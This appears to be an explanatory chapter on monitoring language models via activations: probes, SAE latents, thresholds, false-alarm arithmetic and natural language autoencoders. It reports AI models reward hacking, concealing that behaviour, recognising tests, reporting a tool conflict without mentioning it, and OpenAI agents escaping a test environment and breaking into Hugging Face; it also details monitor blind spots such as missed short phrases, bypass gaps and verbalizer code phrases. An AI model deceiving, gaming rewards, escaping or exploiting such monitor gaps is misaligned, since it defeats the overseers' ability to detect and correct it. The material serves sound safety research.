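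The monitor then combines the token scores. Suppose two sessions have 2,000 tokens each, and each token gets a score between 0 and 1. In the first session, a harmful passage of 20 tokens scores 1 throughout and every other token scores 0. In the second, which is harmless, a single stray token scores 1. The table compares four ways of scoring the two sessions. The last is an exponential moving average, mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 sₜ, where sₜ is the score of the current token. It gives recent tokens more weight.

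| Session score | Harmful passage | Stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over the session | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Highest average over 16 tokens | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Highest exponential moving average | 0.88 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the highest token score flags both sessions and the session average flags neither. The 16-token average and the moving average flag only the harmful session, but with a delay. The 16-token average reaches 0.5 at the eighth harmful token and the moving average passes it at the seventh, so both would miss a harmful phrase of three tokens. Anthropic has worked with both methods. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that the company's Constitutional Classifiers++, a system for blocking misuse, averages probe scores over 16 tokens.

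If a monitor flags sessions by their highest token score, longer sessions are more likely to cause false alarms. If one in 100,000 harmless tokens passes the threshold, independently of the others, the monitor flags 2% of harmless sessions with 2,000 tokens and 18% of those with 20,000. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the false alarms cluster in fewer sessions.

Goodfire notes that activations grow as the context gets longer, which can also make probes unreliable. It therefore tested its detectors on 128-token pieces that overlap by 32 tokens. That is long enough to detect telephone numbers, but detecting lies may require more context.

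### Setting the threshold

An operator can set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms are tolerable and running the monitor on harmless sessions. To flag one harmless session in 1,000, the operator scores 10,000 of them and puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Because only ten sessions are above the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The estimate also holds only if future sessions resemble the ones in the sample.

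The operator then measures recall at that threshold on sessions known to be bad, which are usually much scarcer. These sessions must be different from the ones used to build the monitor. Ke and colleagues kept 15% of their prompts for choosing thresholds and another 15% for the final test, and left the thresholds unchanged for the test. Choosing a threshold on the test data would make the monitor look better than it is.

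Many papers report an AUC, which covers all thresholds at once, instead of choosing one threshold. Ke and colleagues report AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for their detectors of unnecessary and omitted calls, and 0.86 to 0.90 for wrong values. These figures can make the alarms seem more accurate than they would be. If the scores of good and bad cases follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 that catches 93% of bad cases also flags about 3.5% of good ones. With an AUC of 0.86, it would flag about 48% of good cases to catch the same share of bad ones.

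### A second check

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. In an arrangement Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog, a filter that uses little compute clears inputs that are almost certainly safe, and a larger classifier that uses more compute examines the rest. One of the filters tested was a probe with an exponential moving average.

If the probe costs c₁ per session, the classifier costs c₂, and the probe passes on a share e of all sessions, the average cost is

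    c₁ + e c₂

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. If the probe costs 1 unit per session and the classifier costs 100, the two together cost an average of 6.5 units per session, compared with 100 for running the classifier on everything. The factor of 100 is an assumption. Anthropic's blog post gives illustrative costs and withholds the real ones for commercial reasons.

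The classifier checks only the sessions the probe forwards, so it can't catch bad sessions the probe has cleared. If the probe forwards 93% of bad sessions and the classifier recognises 90% of those, overall recall is about 84%. The probe's threshold should therefore be low enough that it forwards nearly all bad sessions, even if most of the sessions it forwards are harmless.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, also recommends combining probes with a prompted classifier, which is a language model instructed to judge the text. The researchers used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that the combination gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

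A second check also takes time. If it needs two seconds and the model writes 50 tokens per second, the operator must either delay the answer by two seconds or let the user see another 100 tokens before the check finishes. For an autonomous agent, the number of actions it can complete during the check matters more.

OpenAI has published some delays for its own monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes activation probes as the first layer. Other models then review the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript before the system alerts a person. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured server. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

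OpenAI also replayed the records of an incident from July 2026, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI expanded the system after that incident, so the replay is a weak test of how it would handle a new one. These times also don't measure how often the system raises false alarms.

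A reviewer that reads only the transcript can easily confirm an alarm for "personal data" when a telephone number is visible. It will probably dismiss an alarm for "deception" if nothing in the text looks suspicious, even though catching such cases is the main reason to read activations. An operator who wants to keep these alarms has to send some of them to a person even when the text looks harmless.

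### Three kinds of detector

The token scores can come from one labelled latent, from a classifier over many latents, or from a probe on the raw activation. For an activation x and latent values z, the three scores are:

    one latent:                  zᵢ
    classifier over latents:     u · z + b
    probe on the activation:     w · x + b

For the last two, researchers fit the weights, u or w, to examples of the concept. The formulas are for linear classifiers, though researchers also use more complex classifiers.

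A classifier over latents can nearly copy a linear probe. If e is the part of the activation missing from the SAE's reconstruction and dᵢ is the direction of latent i, the probe's score is

    w · x + b = Σ zᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · b_dec + w · e + b

Suppose a linear probe has weights w, and an SAE reconstructs the model's activations from decoder directions dᵢ with error e. A classifier that gives latent i the weight w · dᵢ reproduces the probe's score except for the term w · e. If the SAE's reconstruction omits part of the concept, only the probe can detect that part.

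Latents can also have an advantage, because the encoder sets negative values to zero, which a linear probe can't do. That step let a reader separate "French" from "dog" in the one-number example at the start. So in theory neither input is always better, and the amount of training data also matters. A classifier over 32,768 latents has eight times as many weights to learn as a probe on 4,096 numbers, so it can more easily fit chance patterns. If only a few of the latents matter, though, the classifier may need few examples to find them.

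A single latent has no weights to learn, so its accuracy depends on how well the SAE happened to split the activations. Absorption and hedging are the main reasons single latents did worse than probes in the tests described earlier.

The work on tool use suggests that a detector for a known concept doesn't need meaningful parts. Ke and colleagues built detectors from individual neurons in six models from three families. One or two neurons were enough to detect an omitted tool call, 2 to 16 were enough for an unnecessary call, and about 128 were enough for a call with wrong values. These detectors matched or outperformed earlier ones that used 23 to 627 times as many inputs.

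The researchers first narrowed each model to roughly the 3% of neurons that contributed most, on average, in failed or correct runs. However, random neurons from the same layers worked almost as well, lowering the AUC by at most 0.011. Thousands of neurons carry enough of the signal to detect the failure, and naming any individual neuron would not explain the alarm. The name "unnecessary call" comes entirely from how the researchers sorted the training examples.

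### How a probe gets the wrong name

A probe is named after the concept that its two sets of training examples are meant to differ in, so the name is wrong if they also differ in something else. Suppose a researcher trains a "deception" probe on false answers that the model gave while playing a swindler, and on true answers to ordinary questions. The two sets differ both in whether the model is lying and in whether it is playing a role.

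Let ℓ and r be perpendicular unit vectors, where ℓ is the direction for lying and r is the direction for playing a role. If role-play is twice as strong as lying, the activation is ℓ + 2r for the false answers and 0 for the true ones, ignoring whatever the two sets share. A simple probe is the average activation for the false answers minus the average for the true ones, which gives w = ℓ + 2r. The false answers score 5 on this probe and the true ones score 0, so the threshold halfway between them is 2.5.

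| Text | Activation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie told in a role | ℓ + 2r | 5 | Correct alarm |
| A true answer to an ordinary question | 0 | 0 | Correctly silent |
| A true statement made in a role | 2r | 4 | False alarm |
| A lie told outside any role | ℓ | 1 | Missed lie |

This probe would be right every time on new examples from the same two sources. It errs only on the cases in the last two rows, which neither the training examples nor a test from the same sources would include. It would alert an operator to actors and novelists but not to a model that lies on its own initiative, so "playing a role" would be a better name for it.

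Training on equal numbers of all four kinds of text solves this. The average activation is then ℓ + r for lies and r for true statements, so subtracting the second from the first leaves ℓ. With a threshold of 0.5, the new probe gets all four rows right. This works only for confounds that somebody has thought of. If every lie in the training set is also longer than every true statement, the probe may still respond to length.

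A wrong label on a latent can have a similar effect, but an operator can fix it by looking at more of the latent's firings and rewriting the label, without changing the latent. Renaming the swindler probe would make its label accurate, but the operator would still have no detector for lies. To get one, the operator would have to collect new examples and train again.

Researchers can look for confounds by running a probe on a large body of unrelated text and reading the highest-scoring passages. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses this check on a probe for reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task by a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire built the probe's direction from simple, artificial code examples by subtracting averages as above. The internet passages that activated it most included one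 about computers that manufacturers had designed to do well only on speed tests, and one about a program that hid information in an image to pass its own test.

The probe has evidently picked up more than a pattern in the training code, since neither passage is code written to cheat a test. But both passages are about cheating, so a probe for the topic of cheating would pass the same check. Such a probe might also fire on an honest agent that reads a warning about reward hacking. Testing whether the probe detects the act or only the topic takes the same kind of comparison as for deception, with honest and dishonest runs that mention cheating equally often.

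Some probes depend on words that announce the behaviour, such as an instruction to lie in the prompt or an admission in the model's reasoning. These probes may be accurate in tests that contain such words but fail when a model misbehaves without mentioning it. A person reading the text would need the most help in those cases, so tests of behaviour monitors should include them.

### Whether latents improve on raw activations

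Most published comparisons favour probes on raw activations over classifiers on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents when researchers know the concept in advance and have examples of it. Goodfire summarises several of these comparisons in its report on Rakuten. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that the SAE classifiers usually don't outperform the probes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, found that the SAE classifiers also do worse on kinds of text absent from the training data. The team deprioritised SAE research as a result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result when detecting deception.

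Goodfire's comparison had the opposite result. Its detectors had to sort tokens into names, addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and everything else, in English and Japanese. To protect users, Goodfire trained them only on artificial messages, then tested them on real ones from Rakuten. The classifier on latents had higher recall than the probes on raw activations, and its recall fell less between artificial and real messages. Goodfire ran this test itself, and no one else has repeated the comparison on Rakuten's data, which is private.

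Goodfire suggests four possible reasons:

- The change from artificial to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier studies.
- Its SAE had eight latents for every number in the activation, while most earlier ones had 32, so there may have been less feature splitting.
- Its classifier judges single tokens, while two of the earlier studies classified whole prompts using each latent's highest value.
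- Many of the messages are in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

Some evidence supports the last reason. On English text alone, the probe on raw activations did better, so the results are compatible with the earlier studies, which used only English. But the Japanese test also used a different version of the model and a wider SAE, so language isn't the only possible explanation.

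The classifiers differed too. The one on latents was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, while the one on raw activations used XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Goodfire chose the better method for each input and also reported results for a random forest on raw activations. Neither method is a linear probe, so the results don't establish that latents would help a linear classifier.

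Goodfire staff are more cautious in an interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, and acknowledge that classifiers over latents sometimes do worse than classifiers on raw activations. The 2026 studies described here do not overturn the earlier results in general. The detectors of Ke and colleagues needed no SAE, and Google DeepMind calls its Gemini monitors simply "probes".

The case for using SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, because they need no labelled examples. Goodfire argues that this helps companies with dozens of detailed rules and too few examples for each. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used an SAE in this way to find misleading cues in a model that classifies chest X-rays.

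The two methods can also work in sequence. An operator could compare the latents that fired in sessions that went wrong with those that fired in similar sessions that went well, guess the cause, collect examples and train a probe on them. A poor label would then waste some of the operator's time, but it would not appear in an alarm.

### Monitors in use

The detector for Rakuten reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a "sidecar" that runs beside the model answering the user and processes the user's message only for this purpose. An alarm for "telephone number" therefore describes the message, which is all Rakuten needs to filter out personal data. The detector couldn't reveal whether the answering model was concealing something, because it doesn't read that model's activations.

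Goodfire reports an F1 of 96% for this detector, compared with 51% for the same Llama model prompted to find the personal data. An F1 of 96% means that precision and recall are both at least about 92%. Goodfire also says the detector costs a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, which both had comparable scores when asked to judge the text. Adding another probe to the sidecar takes very little compute, but the first one requires running an 8-billion-parameter model on every message.

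Goodfire trained DeBERTa, a smaller language model, to do the task from the text alone. It had about the same recall as the classifier over latents when the detected words had to match the personal data exactly, and it did better when half of the words were enough. So the test supports reading a model's activations over asking the same model a question, but not over training a small text classifier. Goodfire prefers probes because a company can add new ones to the same sidecar without retraining the model or affecting the existing probes.

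The two ways of counting also treat the detector's labels differently. An exact match requires the right boundaries. A partial match requires the detector to flag at least half of the tokens as *any* kind of personal data, so marking a telephone number as an address would count as a success. The wrong label makes no difference to a filter that deletes everything flagged, but it would matter to an operator who reads the labels.

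Google DeepMind states that its research informed the misuse probes now running in the versions of Gemini that people use. The experiments concern prompts, so these probes can raise an alarm before the model starts to write. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. In November 2026, OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal settings where the models use tools. This statement covers all kinds of monitoring, not just probes.

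A monitor can't catch bad sessions that bypass it. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found gaps in an earlier version of OpenAI's system that could let through some traffic it should have checked. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these gaps. If a monitor catches 93% of the bad sessions it checks, but a tenth of all sessions bypass it, its recall across all sessions is about 84%.

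Customers of closed models can monitor less because they can't see activations. *Rogue AI Agents: Is Surface Level Monitoring Enough?* points out that these customers can check outputs, tool calls and logs but must trust the provider with the rest. Companies that run open models can build their own monitors.

If developers also use a monitoring probe to train the model, error rates measured before that training no longer apply. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe can stop detecting the concept after such training, although a new linear probe recovers it in most of their settings.

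### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor flags 93% of bad sessions and 5.5% of harmless ones, and one session in 1,000 is bad. In 100,000 sessions, it will flag 93 of the 100 bad ones and 5,495 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 93 of its 5,588 alarms will be correct, a precision of about 1.7%.

If r is the recall, f the share of harmless sessions flagged and p the share of sessions that are bad, then

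    precision = r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

The monitor's own error rates, r and f, can stay the same while its precision changes enormously:

| Share of sessions that are bad | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

The rate at the top of the table is plausible. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on which of three open models and three sets of tasks it used. Its definition is broad and includes copying a solution from memory. At rates like these, almost every alarm from the monitor above would be correct. The same probe would be far less precise on ordinary customers' sessions if only one in 1,000 involved cheating.

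This also makes precision figures from a balanced test misleading. Ke and colleagues report both the AUC and average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. For omitted calls, the AUC was similar on a Llama model (0.895) and a Gemma model (0.927), but average precision was 0.79 on Llama and 1.00 on Gemma. This is probably because nearly all the Gemma test cases were failures, so almost any alarm would have been right.

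Improving recall barely raises precision when bad sessions are rare. In the example with one bad session in 1,000, raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 1.7% to 1.8%. For half of its alarms to be correct at 93% recall, the monitor could flag at most 0.09% of harmless sessions, about a sixtieth of the original rate.

A second check can achieve much of that reduction. If it confirms 90% of the 93 bad sessions and 2% of the 5,495 harmless ones, about 84 correct alarms and 110 false ones remain, and precision rises to 43%. The 2% may be optimistic, because the probe flagged these harmless sessions and the second check may flag them for the same reason.

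The precision a monitor needs depends on what happens after it flags a session. At 1.7% precision, a company could still afford to have a language model read the flagged sessions, but human reviewers would spend nearly all their time on innocent users. Blocking every flagged session would be worse, because one in 18 harmless sessions would end in a refusal.

Automatic correction can also harm sessions that were going well. Ke and colleagues used their detectors to trigger steering whenever a model seemed about to make a mistake with a tool. Across six models, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6% of the cases where no tool applied, and correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1% of the cases where one did. The rise in correct calls matters because steering every session could have stopped the unnecessary calls just by discouraging tool use.

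### Watching many latents

Feature splitting often forces an operator to watch several latents for one concept, and a general safety monitor may watch a hundred or more. If each one flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, independently of the others, the chance that a harmless session triggers at least one alarm is

    1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

Monitoring the hundred latents together would produce about 9,500 false alarms in 100,000 sessions. Even if it caught all 100 bad sessions, only about 1% of the flagged sessions would be bad.

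Related latents often fire together, which reduces the share of harmless sessions on which at least one fires. If the hundred latents formed ten groups of ten, and all the latents in a group always fired on the same harmless sessions, the share would be 1%. If no two latents ever fired on the same harmless session, it would be 10%, slightly more than if they fired independently.

If a monitor tracks a hundred independent latents and should flag only 0.1% of harmless sessions in total, each latent can flag only about one harmless session in 100,000. Setting such thresholds reliably takes a lot of data, because even a million harmless sessions would produce only about ten false alarms per latent.

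A monitor's alarms are less likely to be correct when the concept they name is rare. Suppose two latents each flag 0.1% of harmless sessions and catch every true case. If the first detects a concept that occurs in one session in 100 and the second detects one that occurs in one session in 100,000, about 91% of the first latent's alarms are correct, compared with only 1% of the second's. The alarms look the same to an operator, who would need an estimate of how common each concept is to know which alarm is more likely to be correct.

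A single classifier over the hundred latents avoids this accumulation of false alarms, because it has one threshold and the operator can set its false-alarm rate directly. Every alarm has the same label, which comes from the classifier's training examples. If the screen also lists the latents that contributed most to the score, their labels are only clues to why the classifier fired, because the operator has not set a false-alarm rate for individual latents.

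## Monitors that describe activations in sentences

A verbalizer describes an activation in sentences, which may include concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas latents and probes can only detect concepts that somebody has already named. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the main design, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An independent researcher, Chalnev, arrived at a very similar method at about the same time.

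### How a natural language autoencoder works

Like an SAE, an NLA turns each activation into a code and then rebuilds the activation from the code. An SAE's code is a list of latent values, while an NLA's code is a short piece of English text. Two language models, both made from copies of the monitored model, do the work:

- The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the vector for one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. It writes four or five short passages.
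- The reconstructor reads only those passages. It has the monitored model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and it converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

If h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, the loss is

    L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

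    FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by regression, with the text as input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that gave the best reconstructions.

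The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, and some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. They therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads text up to a certain token and writes a summary of what a language model might be thinking about at that point. The verbalizer trains to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor trains to do the reverse. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

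A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. Leaving out a logarithm that the researchers apply to the error, the verbalizer's reward for a text z is

    −‖h − R(z)‖² − β ln( V(z | h) / V₀(z | h) )

V is the probability the verbalizer now gives to the text, V₀ is the probability it gave after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A text that the warm-start verbalizer would almost never have written loses reward, even if it reconstructs the activation well.

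The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each reads a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

One test checks whether the words in a description correspond to something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit several times.

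The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction. They steered the model with this direction only at the line break, scaling it to α times the length of the activation. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for a different layer.

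Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem by steering with an edit that doesn't mention odd numbers or any particular answer. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but a line in its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in that line and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

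In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the activation affects the choice of number. They point out that the result would be the same whether the activation encoded a belief about the reward, a copy of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs.

### The audit game

In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Researchers had trained this model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 such flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them while hiding that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the study reported that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

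The agent could talk to the model and use various tools. It won if it discovered that the model had learned that its habits exploited flaws in reward models. Listing the habits was not enough. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

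The SAE in this test had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented flaws in reward models. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the cause directly, most often at the token that marks the start of the model's answer. The NLA's training text contained none of the invented documents, but both of its parts began as copies of the model under investigation, so they may have retained what that model had learned from those documents.

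The NLA still failed in at least 85% of the runs. The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, while one for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but never the link to reward models. Having an NLA didn't help agents find noticeably more of the habits. When agents could search only the early training documents, searching worked well and the NLA didn't improve the results.

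### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description at each and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

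The method flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding, where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also flagged less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations and two of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

The researchers then changed conditions that should affect whether the model believes it is being tested. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the share of flagged transcripts, and steering away lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The share stayed the same or fell for each one, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

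These results show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that the difference needn't be a belief about being tested. An activation that represented artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes in the same way. The labelled latents for evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were similarly ambiguous.

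The percentages also depend on the number of tokens sampled. Sampling more tokens gives more chances of a false alarm, while sampling fewer can miss the model's recognition of a test. If the model represented the test at only 1% of its tokens, a random sample of 50 would include one of them just 39% of the time. Sampling probably explains part of why, in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about suspecting a test more often than the NLA flagged that suspicion. It can't be the whole explanation, because even tokens next to the written remark had descriptions that didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

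### Which claims are false

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are false statements about the text the model has read. For example, the descriptions of the rabbit couplet quote a line about painting in a white jacket that is not in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 split descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and check each against the text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or details. For instance, a passage about Korean historical records led to the false claim that it mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims were at least loosely related to the text.

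*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that about 64% of that NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. An operator could have moderate confidence in a claim like "the text concerns a medical record", but a claim like "the patient is called James" would more likely be wrong than right.

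Two signs help to separate true claims from false ones:

- True claims recur more often. The researchers compared each final token's description with those of the tokens just before it, and a claim that also appeared earlier was more likely to be true.
- True claims matter more for reconstruction. Deleting one increased the error more than deleting a false one did, on average. The pattern was too noisy to settle whether a particular claim was true.

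During training, the rate of false claims from Anthropic's NLAs stayed roughly flat, while reconstruction improved and the writing got worse. The Alignment Forum post reports that for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. That NLA had also trained on much less text.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the text became vaguer. For a passage about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward described an "academic event" in a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only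 for the last 50 of 550 rounds made claims more accurate with little extra vagueness.

The judge in this experiment could check claims only against the text and several possible continuations. It had instructions to ignore claims about the model's inner state, so those claims neither gained nor lost reward. The improvement therefore doesn't show that descriptions such as "the model is hiding its mistake" have become more reliable.

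### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that there is a more fundamental problem than false details. In their view, a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to *identify* an activation, but not that it correctly *explains* what the activation does in the model.

One example is a description with two parts: the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case removing the second would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Replacing the second part with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

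Suppose the verbalizer writes "the model is double-checking its answer" whenever a model is concealing a mistake, and the reconstructor has learned to turn this phrase into exactly the activation for concealing a mistake. The loss is then zero and the FVE is 1, but the sentence is false and would reassure an operator who should be alarmed.

| Check | Result for the code phrase |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Perfect score |
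| Rewording it as "the model is checking its answer again" | Still reconstructs, if the reconstructor responds to the meaning of the phrase |
| Recurrence at neighbouring tokens | Recurs wherever the model is concealing the mistake |
| Deleting the phrase | Reconstruction gets worse, as it would for a true claim |
| Steering against the direction the phrase produces | The model stops concealing the mistake, which exposes the code |

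Only the last check compares the phrase with what the model does. The others test whether the verbalizer and reconstructor use it consistently.

The warm start and the penalty make some codes unlikely. If a verbalizer always writes the same text for an activation, the penalty is β times ln(1/q), where q is the probability of that text after the warm start. The penalty is 0.1β for a true sentence with a q of 90% and 4.6β for a code phrase with a q of 1%, so training favours the true sentence if both reconstruct the activation equally well.

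But this protection depends on what the verbalizer learned during the warm start. Claude's summaries describe visible text, which may show no sign of a concealed mistake. The warm-start verbalizer might then give "double-checking its answer" a probability of 20% and "concealing a mistake" only 1%, so the penalty would favour the false sentence.

The Alignment Forum post tested how much the warm start matters. The researchers asked Claude for deliberately bad guesses about each text and trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on them. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Claude had usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, so a few accurate words may account for most of the score. In another run, the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, and training removed it within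 100 rounds. Training can therefore remove a fixed sentence that carries no information, but a false claim that varies with the activation can remain because it helps identify the activation.

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test, true claims contributed more to reconstruction than false ones, which seems to favour the NLA. Šekrst and Geld answer that false claims close to the topic also contributed more than unrelated ones. One would expect this order if claims closer to the activation contributed more, since true claims about a text are usually the closest. Every claim in the test was about the text, so the test provides no evidence about descriptions of the model's reasons.

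### True descriptions against close rivals

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the gap between identifying an activation and telling what is true of it. The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and the reconstructor replaced a human reader. The reconstructor converted two competing descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation won.

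When the rival description was of a different conversation, the NLA's own description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model rewrite descriptions to make one claim false, in one case by changing only "trademark" to "copyright". The original won 60% of these comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 73%, so the result could be chance.

Changing one word turned the reconstructed vector by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to its existing error. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. By Pythagoras' theorem, which is accurate enough at such small angles, the new error is

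    √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false word therefore adds only 0.06 degrees to the error. Light rewording that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much. If the original error were only 2 degrees, the same false word would add more than half a degree, so a much better reconstructor might detect false words more reliably.

Two features of the experiment helped the NLA. The reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer, and it could compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But the main result comes from 35 conversations and one small NLA. Denamganaï also treated the NLA's descriptions as true, although many probably contained false claims already. The false claims tested were all about the conversation, not what the model intends, so someone with the transcript could have caught them without an NLA.

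Karvonen and colleagues came closer to testing explanations. Bazzani and Mossing report that the team tested whether interpretability methods help predict if an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript alone. A description that correctly gave the reason for an answer should help with such predictions, unless the activation doesn't contain the reason.

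### Reading for themes

Anthropic's researchers know that individual claims in the descriptions are unreliable. They advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes, treating those themes as hypotheses and checking them by other methods.

One of two investigations of Opus 4.6 examined why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations mentioned the foreign language long before the model used it, which suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

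In the other case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

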